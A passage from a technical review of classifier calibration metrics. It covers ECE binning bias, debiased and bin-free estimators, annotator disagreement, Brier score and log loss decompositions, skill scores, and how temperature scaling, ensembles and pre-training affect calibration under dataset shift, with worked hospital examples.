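where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. If all confidences in the bin are the same, only Var(A) = p(1 − p) remains. This is the square of the standard deviation above, so their proof and the simple calculation agree. The bias is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. The covariance term reduces it further for models whose confidence is higher on the answers they get right.

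This bias can reverse a conclusion. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for a family of image classifiers, using 40,000 images. The more accurate models had higher ECE with 15 bins of 2,667 images, but lower ECE with 5,000 bins of eight images. At eight images per bin, sampling noise alone gives an expected gap of 0.11 between confidence and accuracy for a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy, so the plot with 5,000 bins mostly reflected noise.

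### Errors that bins hide

Binning can also make ECE too low. Suppose a bin contains 100 predictions with 62% confidence, of which 78 are right, and 100 with 78% confidence, of which 62 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though confidence is off by 16 percentage points in each group.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, the binned calibration error never exceeds the true one, and that for any choice of bins there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also recalibrated an image classifier and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins, a statistically significant increase.

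ECE misses errors when bins are wide and becomes noisier when they are narrow. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias from noise in squared ECE disappears in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. If the two grow at the same rate, each bin still holds only a few cases, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that ECE then has a "noise floor" that more data cannot remove.

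### Better bins and bias corrections

The easiest improvement is to give each bin the same number of cases instead of the same width. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) tested this by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten real image classifiers, so that they knew the true calibration error, and drew artificial test sets from the curves. Equal-mass bins gave a smaller bias than equal-width bins for every binned metric they tried.

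Modern classifiers are often very confident, so most predictions fall into the top equal-width bin and few fall into the others. This is a particular problem under shift. If 1,000 predictions with 95% accuracy all fall into one bin, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy due to noise is only 0.005. If the model becomes less confident on new data, its predictions spread over more bins and the noise grows, even if the model remains perfectly calibrated. Equal-mass bins avoid this, but their boundaries depend on the data, so reliability diagrams for the old and new sites have different bins.

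Debiased estimators go further and subtract the expected noise. For each bin, the version that Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology computes

(confidence_b − accuracy_b)² − accuracy_b × (1 − accuracy_b) / (n_b − 1)

and then averages over the bins as before. Suppose 50 of 67 predictions with 80% confidence are right. The squared gap is 0.00289 and the correction is 0.00287, so almost nothing remains, as it should if the gap is mostly chance. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed for a given relative precision grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas for the uncorrected estimator it grows with the number of bins itself. In their tests on real image classifiers, the debiased estimate was much closer to the value on the full test set, especially with few cases or many bins.

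The correction applies to squared gaps, and Kumar and colleagues offer only a heuristic version for ordinary ECE. The corrected estimate can be negative when the true error is near zero. The correction also doesn't reveal errors hidden by averaging within a bin. To keep these errors from being hidden, they suggest replacing each of the model's scores with the average score in its bin. The model then outputs only a limited set of values, so binning hides no errors, but the predictions are slightly coarser.

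Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. It assumes that higher confidence means higher accuracy, which is plausible for a well-trained model on familiar data but less certain after a shift. On the simulated classifiers, its average bias was about 31% smaller than that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins, though the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models. Using ordinary ECE to choose among three recalibration methods gave the right choice for three of the ten classifiers, while using the new estimator gave it for seven.

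### Measures without bins

Several newer metrics avoid bins. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues sort the cases by score and keep a running total of outcome minus score, divided by the number of cases. Their metric is the difference between the highest and lowest values of this total. With nothing to tune, an analyst can't fudge the result by choosing convenient bins. Noise still affects the metric, but less than it affects binned ones. For a perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 cases, their theory implies an expected value of about 0.011 at 95% accuracy and 0.025 at 50%, around half the values for 15 bins.

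The drawback is that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In hospital B, both "ill" scores are too high, and the metric is 0.256, the same as the binned error. In hospital C, the running total rises to 0.10 over the patients who score 0.2 and returns to zero over those who score 0.8, so the metric is 0.10, half the binned error.

Kernel methods replace bins with a weighted average in which nearby scores count more. This avoids sharp boundaries but requires choosing a kernel width, which sets how quickly a score's weight falls with distance. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) adds random noise to a model's raw outputs before computing ECE, and shows that choosing the amount of noise is much like choosing a kernel width. A poor choice can make the estimate much less accurate. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one kernel estimator had the smallest bias for perfectly calibrated models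 but by far the largest for realistic ones.

Smooth ECE smooths the difference between outcome and score with a kernel, and automatically sets the kernel's width equal to the resulting error (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). A badly calibrated model therefore gets a wider kernel than a well-calibrated one. The accompanying plots have two practical drawbacks, according to *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024). They do not show how informative the predictions are, and memory limits meant that the paper's test data had to be cut to 5,000 cases.

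A deeper objection to ECE is that a tiny change in the scores can change it greatly. Suppose half the patients are ill and a model gives everyone a score of 0.5, so its calibration error is zero. If every ill patient's score falls to 0.499 and every healthy patient's rises to 0.501, each group's score is 0.501 away from its actual rate of illness, which is 1 for the ill and 0 for the healthy. The true calibration error is therefore 0.501, although each score changed by only 0.001.

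In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) propose a definition that avoids such jumps. They measure how far the scores would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001. They also identify metrics that track the distance and are efficient to compute, including one that uses a kernel. A model can have a small distance without being useful, since the scores in the example rank the patients backwards.

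*V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a function that recalibrates the scores and uses it to estimate the error on separate cases. For absolute errors, the function only has to be right about whether each score is too high or too low, not by how much. Mistakes about the direction do the most harm where the model is badly miscalibrated, but the direction is usually easiest to see there. Some of the labelled cases must be used to fit the function, which is a real drawback when there are only a few hundred from the new site.

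### Intervals and matched test sets

A single value of any calibration metric does not show whether a model is miscalibrated or the result is due to chance. Many researchers add an interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test set with replacement and recomputing the metric. This works badly for ECE because the original test set already contains chance gaps between confidence and accuracy, and resampling carries them over as if they were real and adds more noise. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected squared gap roughly doubles, so an ECE of 0.049 from noise alone becomes about 0.069 in the bootstrap samples. Sun and colleagues confirm in simulations that bootstrap intervals contain the true error less often than they should, especially when the error is small.

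One confidence interval for the squared calibration error uses a debiased estimator and accounts for the fact that, as the test set grows, the estimator's error shrinks at a different rate depending on whether the model is calibrated. The interval includes zero when the data can't rule out perfect calibration. It needs no resampling, but its guarantee holds only for large samples and requires the true calibration curve to be reasonably smooth.

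A simpler check is to simulate the noise floor, which is the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get on this test set. The evaluator keeps the model's confidences, randomly marks each prediction correct with probability equal to its confidence, and computes ECE. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a range of values. If the real ECE lies well within that range, it gives no evidence of miscalibration.

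Failing to detect miscalibration on a small test set is only weak evidence that a model is well calibrated. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable.

To compare two sites, the evaluator should also use the same number of cases and bins at both, for example by drawing repeated random samples from the larger test set. This removes the effect of test set size but not that of accuracy, and it wastes some data. With 1,000 cases at each site, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an estimated calibration error of about 0.021 where it is 95% accurate and 0.049 where it is 50% accurate. A debiased estimator or a separate noise floor for each site accounts for this difference.

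### Whose labels count as correct

All these methods assume that each case has one correct label. In practice, people often disagree, and the dataset records only the majority vote. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) gives an example from a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. If 62% of them choose one answer, 25% another and 13% a third, a model that gives the first answer a probability of 0.62 has matched human opinion. But if every case in the test set were like this, the model's ECE would be 0.38, because it would predict every majority vote correctly with a confidence of only 0.62.

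Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that improving calibration against majority votes can worsen it against the spread of human labels. They study temperature scaling, which corrects over- or underconfidence by dividing a model's raw outputs by one number fitted on held-out data. In an artificial dataset with one ambiguous group, whose labels were split 70% to 30% between two classes, temperature scaling cut ECE against majority votes from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised ECE against labels drawn at random from the annotators' distribution from 6.26% to 9.64%. Temperature scaling had made the model more confident in the ambiguous group because the majority vote was the same for every case there.

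The same problem appears with real annotators. Tao and colleagues used about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and 100 for each of 3,113 sentence pairs. The table gives the ECE of one model on each dataset, measured against the spread of human labels.

| Temperature scaling fitted to | Photographs | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| The full spread of labels | 1.51% | 3.22% |
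| One randomly chosen label per case | 1.45% | 2.82% |

A single label per case worked about as well as the full spread of labels if it came from a randomly chosen annotator rather than a vote, so the remedy doesn't require several annotations per case. Tao and colleagues also report large gains on two sets of skin images, but they had to simulate the disagreement between dermatologists.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with the Brier score. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, fitting the temperature to single labels matched human opinion less well than fitting it to the spread of labels. The average difference was 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language, where people disagree more. The models were small and fairly old, and the largest differences came from a dataset on which they got only about half the answers right. *Calibrate,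 Don't Retrain* (2026) found that models with the same accuracy against majority votes can differ greatly in how well they match the spread of labels. It used three datasets, covering the severity of cyberbullying, abuse and irony. A small calibration step gave most of the improvement that came from retraining on the full spread.

Human opinion is not always the right target. Whether a post is abusive is largely a matter of judgement, so it makes sense to predict the share of people who consider it abusive. But whether a tumour is malignant does not depend on doctors' opinions, so a biopsy result is a better label than either their majority vote or the spread of their votes.

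The labelling method can also distort a comparison between sites. Suppose the old site labels each case by majority vote and the new site uses one annotator per case. On cases with the 62/25/13 split, a model that outputs 0.62 would have an ECE of 0.38 at the old site and close to zero in a large test set from the new site, even though neither the model nor the cases had changed.

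## Scoring whole probabilities with the Brier score and log loss

Calibration metrics give a perfect score to a forecast of the average risk for everyone, and accuracy depends only on which answer each probability leads to. Proper scoring rules avoid both problems by comparing each predicted probability with what happened. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The best-known examples are log loss and the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) traces the term "proper scoring rule" to Winkler and Murphy's 1968 work, also in weather forecasting.

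### Why the true probability scores best

Let p be the predicted probability that a patient is ill, and let y be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The scores for that patient are

Brier score = (p − y)²

log loss = −ln p if the patient is ill, −ln(1 − p) if not

The evaluator averages the Brier score and log loss over the test set, and lower values are better. For an ill patient with a predicted probability of illness of 0.8, the Brier score is 0.04 and the log loss is 0.22. For a healthy patient with the same prediction, they are 0.64 and 1.61.

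Now suppose the patient's true chance of illness is q. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that an error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected score whatever the true risk.

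The expected log loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / [p(1 − p)]. The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the minimum is again at p = q.

Squaring the error matters because the absolute error |p − y| can reward forecasters for claiming certainty they don't have. If the true risk were 0.3, an honest forecast of 0.3 would have an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of zero would have the lowest possible, 0.30. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast on the same side of the threshold gives the same predicted class.

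With more than two classes, log loss uses only the probability of the class that occurred, while the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all classes. Some papers then divide this sum by the number of classes and others don't. Hospital A's Brier score below would be 0.32 if summed over both classes.

### Splitting the Brier score

The three hospitals from the earlier sections give the following scores.

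| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Log loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

To find out what lies behind these totals, the evaluator can group patients by score. Suppose a share w_k of the patients receive the score p_k, and a fraction q_k of them are ill. The algebra for a single patient applies to each group, so

Brier score = sum of w_k (p_k − q_k)² + sum of w_k q_k (1 − q_k)

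The left-hand sum is the calibration error with the gaps squared. The right-hand sum is the refinement error, which measures how mixed the ill and healthy patients are within each group. It is zero when every group is entirely ill or entirely healthy.

Refinement error depends partly on how common the illness is. If π is the overall share of ill patients,

refinement error = π(1 − π) − sum of w_k (q_k − π)²

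The subtracted sum is the resolution, which measures how far the groups' illness rates spread around the average. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out this algebra line by line. Murphy published the version with resolution in 1973, and Bröcker showed in 2009 that every proper score can be split in a similar way, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) recounts.

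| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (squared) | 0 | 0.085 | 0.040 |
| Refinement error | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.240 |
| **Brier score** | **0.160** | **0.160** | **0.280** |
| Resolution | 0.090 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Brier score of the base-rate forecast, π(1 − π) | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.250 |

For hospital B, squaring the two gaps from the previous section gives a calibration error of 0.26 × 0.492² + 0.74 × 0.173² = 0.085.

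The split shows why always giving the base rate no longer earns a perfect score. That forecast puts everyone in one group, so its calibration error and resolution are both zero, and its Brier score is the full π(1 − π). A model beats this forecast whenever the model's resolution is larger than the model's calibration error. In hospital A, the model's Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the base-rate forecast.

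In hospital B, the base-rate forecast has a Brier score of 0.09, better than the model's 0.16. A doctor who took the model's raw scores at face value would have worse probabilities, on average, than one who assumed a 10% risk for everybody. But the model still has useful information. The prevalence correction from the section on label shift removes its calibration error and lowers its Brier score to 0.075.

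The split is exact here because the model gives only two different scores. Most models give thousands, so although the total can be computed without bins, estimating the parts usually requires binning the scores, which causes the same problems as it does for ECE.

### Skill scores

The raw Brier score is the same in hospitals A and B because the model is right about 80% of the patients in both, and a right answer adds the same amount to the score in either hospital, as does a wrong one. But a score of 0.16 is good where half the patients are ill and poor where a tenth are. The difficulty of the cases can easily affect the score more than the quality of the forecasts does. Hoessly calculates that a perfect forecast for a patient with a 20% risk has an expected score 0.07 higher than one for a patient with a 10% risk, which is seven times what a 10-percentage-point error in a forecast adds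 to the expected score.

Hoessly also simulated patients whose risks came from models of osteoporosis and smoking. Osteoporosis forecasts that were 10 points too high had a median Brier score of 0.064, while perfect smoking forecasts had 0.168. Choosing by raw score would therefore favour the flawed forecasts.

A skill score corrects for this by comparing the model with the base-rate forecast:

skill = 1 − Brier score / [π(1 − π)] = (resolution − calibration error) / [π(1 − π)]

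A perfect skill score is 1, and a score of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the base rate. The model's skill is 0.36 in hospital A, −0.78 in B and −0.12 in C, which shows the problem in B that was not visible in the raw score. The same calculation for log loss gives 0.28, −0.54 and −0.12. Ferrer and Ramos report the ratio without subtracting it from 1, so in their tables a value above 1 is worse than the base rate.

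However, the reference forecast needs the OOD base rate. If the evaluator of hospital B used the old rate of 50%, the reference would score 0.25 and the model's skill would be 0.36, the same as in A. A labelled OOD test set supplies a base rate, but it may differ from the rate in deployment, since organisers often add extra cases of a rare disease. Ferrer and Ramos suggest averaging the score within each class and then weighting the classes by their expected frequencies.

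The reference also uses B's base rate, which nobody at hospital A could have known. A skill score can therefore be negative just because the model needs a correction for prevalence. With that correction, the model's skill in B is 0.17.

That is still less than half of its skill in A, although its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both hospitals. Skill scores are therefore still hard to compare across sites. In Hoessly's osteoporosis simulation, even perfect forecasts beat the base rate by only about 0.011, a skill of roughly 0.17, because most people's true risks were close to the average. Comparisons can mislead even when the base rates are equal. In two simulations, half the patients were ill on average. Forecasts with random errors of up to 20 percentage points had a median Brier score of 0.179 when the true risks ranged evenly from 0 to 1, while perfect forecasts had 0.200 when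 the risks clustered around 50%. The reference is 0.25 in both, so the flawed forecasts also have the higher skill score. Brier scores are most useful for comparing models on the same test set.

### Confident errors and wrong labels

The Brier score for one patient can't exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit. A model that gives zero probability to something that happens has an infinite log loss, however good its other predictions are.

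This makes log loss sensitive to wrong labels, which are a particular risk in hastily labelled OOD data. Suppose two models answer all 1,000 cases correctly, one with 99.99% confidence and the other with 95%, but ten of the recorded labels are wrong.

| | 99.99% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, all labels correct | 0.0001 | 0.051 |
| Log loss, ten labels wrong | 0.092 | 0.081 |
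| Brier score, all labels correct | 0.0000 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score, ten labels wrong | 0.0100 | 0.0115 |

Ten bad labels are enough to reverse the ranking by log loss, but not the ranking by Brier score.

Log loss's harsh penalty is sometimes right. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of training a model to predict clicks on online adverts, and shifted the data by randomly replacing some input categories. One method trained so badly that its median log loss was 7.48, while its Brier score, summed over both classes, was 0.512. Predicting 50% every time would give a log loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.50. The failed model is only slightly worse than this baseline by Brier score, but more than ten times worse by log loss.

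Hoessly discusses a smaller example, in which an event has a 10% chance of happening. A forecast of zero has an expected Brier score of 0.10 and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125, so the forecaster who calls the event impossible gets the better score. Log loss reverses the ranking, with an expected loss that is infinite for the forecast of zero and 0.40 for the forecast of 25%. Most people would probably prefer the log loss ranking, at least if the event were a cancer.

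Ferrer and Ramos explain that both scores average the loss from acting on the probabilities over all possible decision thresholds, but the Brier score gives less weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. They therefore recommend log loss by default, especially for high-stakes uses, such as a clinic that may act on a risk of 1%. That advice depends on trustworthy labels. An evaluator who doubts them can report both scores and recheck the few cases that contribute most to log loss.

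The two scores can also disagree about whether a remedy works. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added artificial cloud to satellite images and tested classifiers built on 16 image-processing networks. For the Prithvi network under the heaviest cloud, averaging five classifiers instead of using one cut log loss by 3.29 but raised the Brier score by 0.066 and ECE by 0.027. Averaging probably helps log loss most because it prevents an enormous penalty if even one of the five classifiers gives the true class a little probability.

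### Why ECE can rank models differently

ECE measures only calibration, so a model can improve its ECE while its predicted probabilities become less informative. Proper scores reflect both changes. For example, Ovadia and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that used dropout on ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages the resulting predictions. The table gives medians over all corruptions.

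| | Ordinary network | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.102 | **0.043** |
| Brier score (summed over classes) | **0.733** | 0.754 |
| Log loss | **2.91** | 3.05 |

Dropout more than halved ECE, but the ordinary network had a better Brier score and log loss. Someone choosing between the two by ECE would have picked the model with worse probabilities.

The same thing happens without a shift. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ferrer and Ramos compared a recalibrated ResNet-20 network with an uncorrected RepVGG network. ResNet-20 had the lower ECE (0.8% against 3.2%), but RepVGG made fewer errors and had the lower log loss. RepVGG's log loss was 0.092 times that of the base-rate forecast, while ResNet-20's was 0.101 times. After recalibration, RepVGG's ratio fell to 0.074.

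Top-label ECE can also be low when the probabilities are terrible. One of their speaker-recognition systems had a top-label ECE of 1.8%, but its log loss was 1.97 times that of the base-rate forecast. Recalibration cut that ratio to 0.008, so the system separated the voices almost perfectly and nearly all of its original loss came from miscalibration.

### Proper scores as the main metric

Ferrer and Ramos conclude that evaluators should judge probabilities by proper scores alone and use calibration metrics only to diagnose faults during development. Papers that report ECE usually add accuracy or AUROC to cover what ECE leaves out, but readers then have no rule for choosing between a model with better ECE and one with better accuracy. A proper score ranks the two models by a single number that reflects the quality of the decisions people could make with their probabilities. For example, a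 slightly overconfident model that separates ill from healthy patients well is more useful than a perfectly calibrated model that can't separate them.

However, a single score mixes calibration with the ability to separate cases. The Brier score rises from 0.16 in hospital A to 0.28 in hospital C, with a third of the increase due to miscalibration and two thirds to worse separation, but you can't tell this from the scores alone. The distinction matters because a small correction can fix miscalibration, while lost separation may require a new model or a better scanner. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) notes that combining several models can improve a proper score while making calibration worse.

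For the same reason, a good Brier score is not evidence of good calibration. The score is 0.16 in hospital A, where there is no miscalibration, although *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a measure of "total calibration". The Brier score also doesn't show the direction of errors. In another of Hoessly's simulations, the median score was 0.176 both for forecasts that were all 10 points too high and for forecasts that were too high or too low at random, although only the first set overstated the average risk.

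It makes sense to choose between models by a proper score and to report its components, including calibration. Calibration matters even if nobody can change the system, because a doctor who reads "80%" on a screen still needs to know that the outcome occurs in 31% of such cases in hospital B. Ferrer and Ramos go too far when they say that calibration has no practical role in such an evaluation.

Recalibrating the model gives estimates of the calibration and refinement errors without bins. The improvement in the score estimates the calibration error, and the remaining score estimates the refinement error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that these estimates are exact if the recalibration is the best possible. It also finds that the two errors reach their lowest points at different stages of training, so the model with the lowest total loss may have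 neither the lowest calibration error nor the lowest refinement error.

The result depends on the type of recalibration. Temperature scaling can't correct a change in class frequencies, so it misses the resulting miscalibration, as Ferrer and Ramos show in simulations. Hospital B is an extreme case. Temperature scaling moves the scores of 0.8 and 0.2 towards or away from 0.5 by the same amount, and since the model is right 80% of the time overall, the best fit leaves both scores unchanged. The estimated calibration error would be zero, but the true calibration error accounts for about half of the log loss of 0.50. Adding a constant to the log odds, as the prevalence correction does, removes all of this error. The evaluator needs labelled OOD cases to fit the recalibration and separate ones to measure the improvement.

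### Calibration errors derived from proper scores

Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, turn the calibration part of a proper score into a separate metric. For each prediction, they take its expected score minus the expected score of the true class frequencies among cases with the same prediction. Averaging this difference over all cases gives a "proper calibration error". For the Brier score, the difference is the squared gap between the prediction and those frequencies, which averages 0.085 in hospital B. For log loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which averages 0.25 there. If the score is strictly proper, the error is zero only when the full list of probabilities is calibrated, so it can't miss errors the way top-label ECE does.

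In general, this calibration error has no unbiased estimator, because the true class frequencies are unknown. Gruber and Buettner therefore use the Brier score as an upper limit. The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, and refinement error is never negative, so the calibration error can't be larger than the Brier score. They take the square root of the calibration error and the Brier score, which gives a limit of 0.40 in hospital B, where the true value is 0.29. But the limit is also 0.40 in hospital A, where the true value is zero. The limit becomes tight only as accuracy approaches 100%, and a shift that lowers accuracy usually makes it looser.

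The Brier score is more useful for measuring how much a recalibration helps. A recalibration that always maps different predictions to different values leaves the refinement error unchanged, so any change in the Brier score is a change in calibration error. In hospital B, correcting the scores for prevalence removes the whole calibration error of 0.085, lowering the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.075. Gruber and Buettner tested this approach on several image classifiers. With common calibration metrics, the estimated improvement changed with the size of the test set, and some metrics wrongly indicated that recalibration had done harm when the test set was small. Estimates from the square root of the Brier score stayed stable. The method works only for comparing one model before and after recalibration on the same data, because two different models usually differ in refinement error too.

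## What happens to calibration when the data change

Developers usually have labels only for ID data, so they check and correct a model's calibration on ID data before using the model on data that differ. This works only if good ID calibration predicts good OOD calibration. Researchers have tested this on many thousands of models since 2019, with results that seem to conflict. Taken together, the results suggest that ID calibration is a fair guide to OOD calibration under mild shifts but a poor one under severe shifts, where OOD calibration depends mostly on whether a model becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate.

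### One temperature for two datasets

Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct a neural network's confidence. The network produces a raw output z_k for each class k, and the probability of that class is

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / sum over all classes j of exp(z_j / T)

Developers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out in-distribution data. An uncorrected network has T = 1. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence in every answer, and one below 1 raises it. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too.

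With two classes, temperature scaling divides the log odds by T. Suppose a model gives every answer log odds of 4, which means 98% confidence, but gets only 88% of ID cases right. A temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to 88%. Now the data change and accuracy falls to 60%, while the raw outputs stay the same. The table shows confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

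| Temperature | Confidence | Gap on ID data | Gap on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | +10 | +38 |
| 2 | 88% | 0 | +28 |
| 4 | 73% | −15 | +13 |
| 9.9 | 60% | −28 | 0 |

No temperature suits both datasets. The ID temperature would carry over only if the raw outputs shrank by the right amount on unfamiliar inputs.

Temperature scaling can make calibration worse on OOD data. If a model has 73% confidence and is right on 88% of ID cases, the best temperature is 0.5, which raises its confidence to 88%. On OOD data with 60% accuracy, its overconfidence then grows from 13 points to 28.

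In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images distorted in 16 ways, each at five intensities. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE when the distortion was slight, but ECE rose sharply as the distortion grew. The scaled models were still much better calibrated than the uncorrected ones. When the researchers rotated handwritten digits or moved them sideways, nearly every alternative they tried had a better Brier score than temperature scaling. A Bayesian method that learns a distribution over the network's weights performed best on heavily shifted digits, although it was the least accurate on the original test set.

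In August 2026, Lehmann and colleagues reported a similar failure for satellite images. They took 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple linear classifier on top of each without changing the encoder. Eight encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used random features as a baseline. The researchers fitted each temperature on 400 clean images per dataset, then added artificial cloud at five levels of severity. At level 3, temperature scaling changed the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on ordinary photographs.

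These averages include changes in both directions. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of one satellite encoder, Prithvi, by 0.066 and raised that of Swin-Tiny, a general-purpose encoder, by 0.069. Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident on clean images, so temperature scaling raised its confidence, while cloud lowered its accuracy.

Developers can deliberately choose a temperature that is too high for ID data. In 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a study of 420 models and eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays, tissue slides and wildlife photographs. The shifts were real, such as new scanners, staining methods and locations. For recalibration, the researchers added about one photograph of a texture, unrelated to any of the tasks, for every ten ID images. This improved calibration under shift on all eight datasets. Plain temperature scaling with textures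 did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data, so the extra images seem to matter more than the method.

A texture belongs to none of the classes, so fitting to textures presumably lowers confidence across the board, like the temperature of 4 in the table. That would explain the trade-off between ID and OOD calibration that Roschewitz and colleagues found on five of the eight datasets, especially in ECE. The same pattern appeared when training combined label smoothing, which softens the training labels, with a penalty on confident predictions. Without any recalibration, this combination gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight datasets, but it often made ID calibration worse among models that started from large pre-trained networks. Lehmann and colleagues found a steeper trade-off when they replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a method with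 built-in uncertainty. This roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

A more promising idea is to lower confidence only on unfamiliar images. One method does this by adjusting the temperature for each image according to its distance from familiar ones. In tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, it helped substantially on mammograms, made some recalibration methods worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on several other datasets.

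### Ensembles and pre-training

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several models, which can lower confidence more on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. Suppose five models each have 90% confidence in one of two classes. On a familiar case they all choose the same class, and the average is 90%. On an unfamiliar case, three might choose one class and two the other, and the average for the majority class falls to 58%.

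Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles of ten separately trained networks had the lowest ECE under the stronger distortions. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help under medium or strong distortion, so the gain did not come from size alone.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models improved both ID and OOD calibration. Recalibrating each model before averaging worked better under shift, while recalibrating the average worked better on ID data. This may be because averaging leaves the ensemble slightly underconfident on ID data. Recalibrating afterwards would then raise its confidence on all data, including shifted data, where the increase harms calibration. Adding textures to the calibration set often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence enough.

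Lehmann and colleagues found less consistent results. Under the heaviest cloud, ensembling cut one encoder's ECE by 0.182 but slightly raised Prithvi's. Each ensemble consisted of five linear classifiers on the same frozen encoder. All five received the same features, so their predictions could vary less than those of separately trained networks.

Starting from a large pre-trained model also tends to help. Roschewitz and colleagues found that such models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both on ID data and under shift, whichever recalibration method they used. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pre-trained models with 3 million to 600 million parameters. They used five datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and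 sketches, and held out one domain of each for testing. OOD calibration error fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, and larger pre-training datasets also reduced it. VGG and MLP-Mixer, two older or less common families of networks, were among the exceptions.

Minderer and colleagues found no consistent effect of pre-training data on in-distribution (ID) calibration. One of their networks had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0185 whether it was pre-trained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. The two findings are compatible, since more data could help a model handle unfamiliar images without changing its calibration on familiar ones.

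The kind of pre-training may also matter. On clean images, the satellite and general-purpose encoders tested by Lehmann and colleagues had almost the same average accuracy (0.847 and 0.839) and ECE (0.034 and 0.038). Under cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, the satellite encoders had the higher average ECE at every severity. Their internal representations also changed less when the images deteriorated, with an average similarity of 0.82 (where 1 means no change), compared with 0.61 for the general-purpose encoders. If the representation hardly changes, the confidence of the classifier that uses it is unlikely to fall much.

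This explanation is tentative. Encoders whose representations changed less tended to have larger increases in ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, but the correlation was statistically significant in only six. The two groups also differ in architecture and in how much their training images were blurred and recoloured. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had a stable representation but made the fewest confident errors on images that had moved far from their original representation.

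### Whether the best-calibrated models stay the best

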